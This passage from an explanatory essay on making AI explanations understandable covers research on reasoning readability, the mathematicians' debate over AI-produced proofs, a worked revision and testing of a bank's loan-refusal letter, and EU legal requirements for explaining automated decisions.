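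R1's original reasoning produced the most accurate model in three of the four cases. Bhambri and colleagues then had 100 people, 25 for each kind of text, rate five examples. On a scale from 1 to 5, R1's reasoning scored 3.46 for how easy each step was to follow, while the summaries scored 4.54 and the program's steps 4.84. People also found R1's reasoning the most mentally demanding. The program's steps were the easiest to follow but improved accuracy the least.

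These are ratings, and the experiment did not test whether people could predict anything from the text. It used small models and one type of question, and newer models may reason in a different style. It still shows that training a model for accuracy does not automatically make its reasoning readable.

Bhambri and colleagues recommend using one text to improve the model's performance and a separate one to explain its answers to users. That would make the explanation easier to read but bring back the conflict between simplicity and faithfulness. Participants found the summaries clearer than the original and more consistent with the facts in the question, but they had no way to judge whether either text described what the model had done.

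### Proofs that nobody has grasped

In mathematics, an explanation can be true and complete and still leave people without understanding. A proof checker is a program that verifies whether each step of a proof follows logically from earlier ones. A proof that passes has no false or missing steps, so it meets both of Kulesza and colleagues' standards. Each step may involve only two or three statements, well within the limits of working memory. But a person could approve thousands of steps without seeing why the theorem is true, because nothing marks which steps contain the idea behind the proof and which are routine.

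AI systems have made this question urgent because they can now solve major open problems. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Terence Tao, who signed it, posted it on his blog. Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the field a week earlier.

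The signatories argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new insight. Mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until a student could learn it from a textbook. The signatories fear that AI companies will produce solutions too quickly for anyone to do this work. The view that mathematics exists for understanding is older than AI. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) traces it to William Thurston, who held that mathematicians should ask how they advance human understanding, not how they prove theorems.

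Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, objects that some mathematicians want understanding and solve problems to get it, while others want to solve problems and seek understanding as a means to that. He doesn't think either group is wrong.

Gowers also tells a story that supports the signatories. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with the claim that two cubes never add up to another cube. He wrote down the cubes and took the differences between neighbours, then the differences between those:

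- Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- Differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- Differences again: 12, 18, 24
- And again: 6, 6

He noticed that other powers also always end in a constant. This did not prove the theorem, but finding the pattern himself helped him understand the subject much better when he later met it in lessons, and a finished proof from a machine would not have given him that understanding.

Others think the declaration asks for too much understanding. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians have always relied on theorems whose proofs they have not fully understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. Nguyen concludes that building on machine-checked proofs adds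 to what mathematicians can do.

In the other reply, M. Levent Doğan agrees that understanding matters more than results, but notes that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for producing papers. He also questions the assumption that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without improving at the rest of mathematics.

Nguyen is right that people can use a theorem without understanding its proof. An engineer can rely on a checked result the way a driver relies on a speedometer. But a mathematician might learn how to attack the next problem from the idea behind the proof, and can't learn that from the theorem alone. If AI systems learn to explain their proofs well, a good way for mathematicians to test their understanding will be to try the idea on a problem the explanation didn't cover.

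Users of a symptom checker are in a weaker position than a mathematician who cannot follow a proof. The mathematician can at least have a program check the proof, because the rules of logic determine what counts as correct, but no program can check in the same way whether a user should see a doctor today.

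## How should an explanation for users be written and tested?

Suppose the bank that refused the man's loan replaces its quarter-of-income rule with an AI system that uses fourteen facts about each applicant. The man still earns $40,000 and wants $12,000 for a van, and the new system refuses him too. The bank's first draft of an explanation lists the weights, with negative numbers counting against him:

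| Factor | Weight | Factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested principal | −0.21 | Residential stability | +0.04 |
| Gross annual income | +0.17 | Recent enquiries | −0.03 |
| Existing credit obligations | −0.16 | Age of oldest account | +0.03 |
| Adverse credit event (24 months) | −0.14 | Housing tenure | +0.02 |
| Amortisation period | −0.09 | Dependants | −0.02 |
| Revolving utilisation | −0.06 | Mean deposit balance | +0.01 |
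| Employment tenure | +0.05 | Application channel | −0.01 |

He can see that the size of the loan counted most against him, but not how much less he would have to borrow.

### Revising the draft

The bank first has to decide what the refused loan applicant should be able to do after reading the explanation. He needs to decide whether to apply again and for how much, and to notice any errors in the bank's records about him. He doesn't need to find faults in the software. When Kinney and Lombrozo's participants summarised data, they left out details that would not affect their decision, but they were not using an AI system. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) uses a refused loan as its example of a case that calls for the reasons behind one decision, not an account of the whole system, but it presents that distinction as a hypothesis.

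Next, the explanation should focus on what would have led to approval, because the man wants to know why the bank refused him instead of approving him. Psychologists found that people explain ordinary events by citing what differs from the alternative they have in mind. The evidence from AI users is weaker. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) reports that participants in Warren, Byrne and Keane's experiment with the drink-driving app judged 63.6% of new cases correctly after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% after none.

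The bank must also choose which changes to suggest. Kenny and colleagues describe a study by Tominaga and colleagues in which Japanese participants imagined that a bank had refused them a loan. The participants tended to be less willing to follow advice that required larger changes, though the correlation was only moderate. The man could hardly raise his income by $8,000, so the bank should suggest something easier.

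To shorten the list, the bank reruns the system with altered versions of his application. Nine of the fourteen factors would have to change implausibly far to reverse the decision. The other five are the amount, the repayment period, his income, what he already repays each month and a payment he missed in March. People usually cite only one or two causes when they explain things to one another. Short lists may also help AI users, since people who saw two multipliers predicted an apartment-pricing model's outputs better than people who saw eight.

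Five separate factors are still too many to relate at once. Halford's participants struggled with four, although that was a laboratory task with graphs. But the reruns show that four of the bank's factors affect the decision through one quantity, the share of monthly income that would go on repayments. For applicants like the man, the system's limit is 25% if they have missed a payment in the past two years and 30% if they haven't. Ignoring interest, repaying $12,000 over two years would cost him $500 a month. He already repays $400, so his repayments would total $900 of his $3,333 monthly income, or 27%.

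The bank should do this calculation for him and put the result next to the limit. Classroom research on split attention supports keeping them together. So does Lage and colleagues' experiment with AI users, who answered faster when concepts were written into the rules themselves.

The bank can then replace its own terms with plainer ones, such as "missed payment" for "adverse credit event" and "what you already repay" for "existing credit obligations". Cruz and Lombrozo found that jargon can hide a gap in an explanation, but their participants were reading about science. Lage and colleagues studied AI users and found that new concepts slowed them down.

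The remaining factors can go behind a link. He might want to complain about one of them, so the bank should list all fourteen there with the values it recorded for him. But most of the AI users in Kim and colleagues' study never opened a link, so everything he needs for his next step should stay in the letter:

> We did not approve your loan because repayments would take 27% of your monthly income: $500 for this loan and the $400 you already repay, out of $3,333.
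>
> Your limit is 25%, because our records show that you missed a payment in March. Otherwise it would be 30%, and we would have approved the loan.
>
> We would approve $10,000 over two years or $12,000 over three years.
>
> If you did not miss a payment in March, tell us and a member of staff will review the decision.
>
> See all the information we used.

Before sending this, the bank should run both suggested loans through the actual system, because a slightly wrong cut-off can mislead people, as in Rawshan and colleagues' experiment with AI users.

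Each of these steps has some support, but no experiment has tested the whole sequence. The bank therefore has to test the letter itself.

### Six ways to test it

No single test covers everything the bank needs to know.

| Test | What the reader does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | Predicts the system's output for another applicant | Whether he would use the explanation if nobody asked him to predict anything |
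| Counterfactual simulation | Predicts the output if he borrowed $11,000, or finds a change that would win approval | Whether he understands cases unlike the original |
| Transfer to new cases | Applies what he learned to a different kind of problem, such as a joint application, without the letter | Why he failed, since the letter may not have covered such cases |
| Delayed recall | States the limit and the reason for it a week later | Whether he can use what he remembers |
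| Time taken | Answers against a clock | Whether a quick answer was a guess |
| Satisfaction | Rates the letter from 1 to 7 | Whether he understood it |

The results also depend on who takes the tests and what is at stake. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real people and real tasks. Refused applicants would read the letter and decide what to do next.
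- Human-grounded evaluation uses real people and simplified tasks. Members of the public might predict the system's decisions about invented applicants.
- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. The bank would calculate a measure that is supposed to track clarity, such as the number of factors mentioned.

The third level requires few resources, and Doshi-Velez and Kim think it most appropriate when experiments with people have already validated the measure. Counting factors would be a poor measure here because a list of the five largest weights would include the same five factors as the letter but leave out the limit. For application-grounded tests, Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones that people write. The bank could ask an experienced loan officer to write a letter and test that too.

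### What simulation tests have found

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tried to close several loopholes in simulation tests. An explanation can give away the output it explains, so in forward simulation they explained some cases and tested people on others. In counterfactual simulation, they explained the original case and asked about an edited version. If the AI system is usually right, people can also score well by working out the correct answer, so the researchers included equal numbers of cases it got right and wrong. They also tested everyone on the same cases before and after showing the explanations.

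The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One AI system sorted film reviews into positive and negative, and another predicted whether a person earned over $50,000 a year. The students saw one of five kinds of explanation: weights, rules, a similar typical case (a prototype), a series of edits that reversed the output, or a combination of all four.

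Only two results were clearly positive. Weights raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data, and prototypes raised it by 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation. The combined explanation was among the highest rated but did not clearly improve accuracy. Higher ratings did not reliably mean more correct answers. For film reviews, the estimated effect of one more rating point ranged from a loss of 2.9 percentage points to a gain of 5.2.

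One film review shows how an explanation can fail. The system classed "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and the rule given as an explanation attributed this to the word "bittersweet". When the review was edited to change three words, including "bittersweet" to "teary", the output became negative. Only 7 of 13 answers predicted this. The rule gave readers no information about what would happen without the word "bittersweet".

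Hase and Bansal urge caution because an experiment with so few students could have missed moderate benefits. Some students also found it hard to remember what they had learned, because they couldn't look back at the explained cases. The man could keep his letter, so a test that takes it away would be harder than his real situation.

### When the test differs from the real task

Simulation tests make people study the explanation, which they might not do when they have a decision to make. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020), one group of 183 people looked at pictures of meals and predicted whether a simulated AI system would judge each meal to be above a certain percentage of fat. In a separate experiment, participants made that judgement themselves, 65 of them with the system's recommendations and explanations.

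Some explanations showed four pictures of meals that the system treated as similar, and others listed the ingredients it had recognised. Everyone who received explanations saw both kinds.

| | Predicting the AI's decision | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Preferred the ingredient list | 38% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
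| Correct when the AI was wrong, with ingredient list | 41% | 48% |

The prediction task gave the opposite result from the real task about which explanation people preferred, and it did not show that similar meals helped people catch the system's mistakes. Ratings were misleading even in the real task, where most people preferred the ingredient list although they caught fewer mistakes with it.

Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. The experiments covered only one topic and two kinds of explanation, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds in either task. The findings therefore support including a real decision in the test, but they do not show that prediction tasks are useless.

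Asking people to think aloud can also change the result. When 11 people talked through their decisions in person, 8 preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made them think harder about the explanations. The bank could still use this method to find confusing sentences in its letter, but it would be observing unusually careful readers.

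### Scoring two drafts

The bank's marketing department prefers a different letter: "Our affordability model weighed fourteen indicators of your financial profile. Your debt-service position fell outside our acceptable risk band." The bank compares it with the revised letter by having people who have applied for loans imagine themselves in the man's place. They keep the letter in front of them and predict the system's decision in four cases:

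1. He asks for $12,000 over three years. His repayments would be $733 a month, or 22%, so the system approves.
2. He asks for $11,000 over two years. His repayments would be $858, or just under 26%, so it refuses.
3. His sister has the same income and repayments and asks for the same loan, but has never missed a payment. Her share is 27% and her limit is 30%, so it approves.
4. A neighbour who has never missed a payment earns $30,000, already repays $400 a month and asks for the same loan. Her share would be 36%, so it refuses.

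The first two questions test counterfactual simulation and the last two test forward simulation. Two of the correct answers are approvals and two are refusals, so a person who always gives the same answer gets half of them right. Participants then choose a new application to submit for the man, a task closer to the decision he faces. The table shows invented results for 120 people, 40 in each group.

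| | No explanation | Marketing's letter | Revised letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction (1–7) | – | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Correct predictions (out of 160) | 80 | 88 | 128 |
| Chose an application the system would approve (out of 40) | 14 | 15 | 29 |

People like marketing's letter better, but they learn little from it. It raises the share of correct predictions from 50% to 55%, which is 10% of the possible improvement. The revised letter raises that share to 80%, which is 60% of the possible improvement. About twice as many people also choose an application that would succeed.

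The bank should also look at which questions people got wrong. If most of the errors with the revised letter were about the sister, readers probably missed that the lower limit applies only after a missed payment, and the bank could rewrite that sentence. The ratings are still worth collecting, because applicants may not finish a letter they dislike.

### Language models as stand-in readers

Testing drafts on people is slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using language models instead. Kenny and colleagues gave 14 models adapted versions of five earlier studies with human participants. They mainly checked whether the models put the explanations in the same order as people had. The average score was 0.65, on a scale where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order.

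That is less impressive than it sounds, because three of the studies had only three explanations to rank. Half of the six possible orders score 0.5 or more, so a model could often reach 0.5 by chance. Two Claude models scored −0.5 on one of these studies, in which health professionals had used explanations to improve an AI system.

The models rated how willing they would be to follow 200 suggestions about loans. The ratings fell as the suggested changes grew larger, with an average correlation of 0.51, and the direction matched what Tominaga and colleagues had found in people. Kenny and colleagues recommend using models to complement user studies, especially for comparing very different kinds of explanation. The bank's later drafts may differ by only a sentence or two, which makes a model's ranking of them less reliable.

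A model may also learn more from an explanation than a person does. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer altered versions of yes-or-no questions. One kind of alteration turned "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" into a question about a sports car. When participants could read GPT-4's explanation of its original answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

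Two language models did a similar task with explanations from three models. The stronger one's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points and the weaker one's by about 30. On the questions that people also answered, the model's predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. Testing the explanations only on language models would have greatly overestimated how much they help people.

Other results also count against replacing people with models. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, found that GPT-4o did not accurately simulate the behaviour of 30 participants. *ConSim* (2025) uses models to test explanations on a large scale, but treats the results as an approximation that can justify a later study with people.

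Models may be more useful for improving the test. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes a tool that generates 50 simulated participants, each with a biography, to try out a study before people take part. The bank could use such a tool to find ambiguous questions and correct them before asking real applicants.

### What European law requires

If the man lived in the European Union, the bank would also have to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 12 requires companies to give people information about the use of their data in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, using clear and plain language". Another article gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind a fully automated decision that significantly affects them.

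The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained how these duties fit together in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit company, Dun & Bradstreet, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

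An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, the value she had been given for each factor and the ranges that produced those values. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. The main purpose of the information is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it, which they can't do without understanding the reasons for it.

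The bank's list of fourteen weights would probably fail for the same reason. The letter is closer to what the court wanted. The Court of Justice's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the judgment, says it may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The company must also describe the procedure it actually applied, so a clear but unfaithful letter would not be enough. If the company believes the information contains trade secrets, it must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

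Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. When a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, people can ask the organisation using a high-risk AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (agentliability-eu, *EU AI Act Article 86*). Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026), so Article 86 could also help an applicant whose loan officer made the final decision after consulting such a system.

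The date from which applicants can rely on Article 86 is less clear. Under *Article 113*, as amended in July 2026, the Act has generally applied since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the postponed provisions. But Article 86 covers only systems classified as high-risk, and the classification rules for credit systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, so the right may have no effect on loans before then. In the meantime, an applicant refused by a fully automated system can still use the GDPR right that the Austrian customer relied on.
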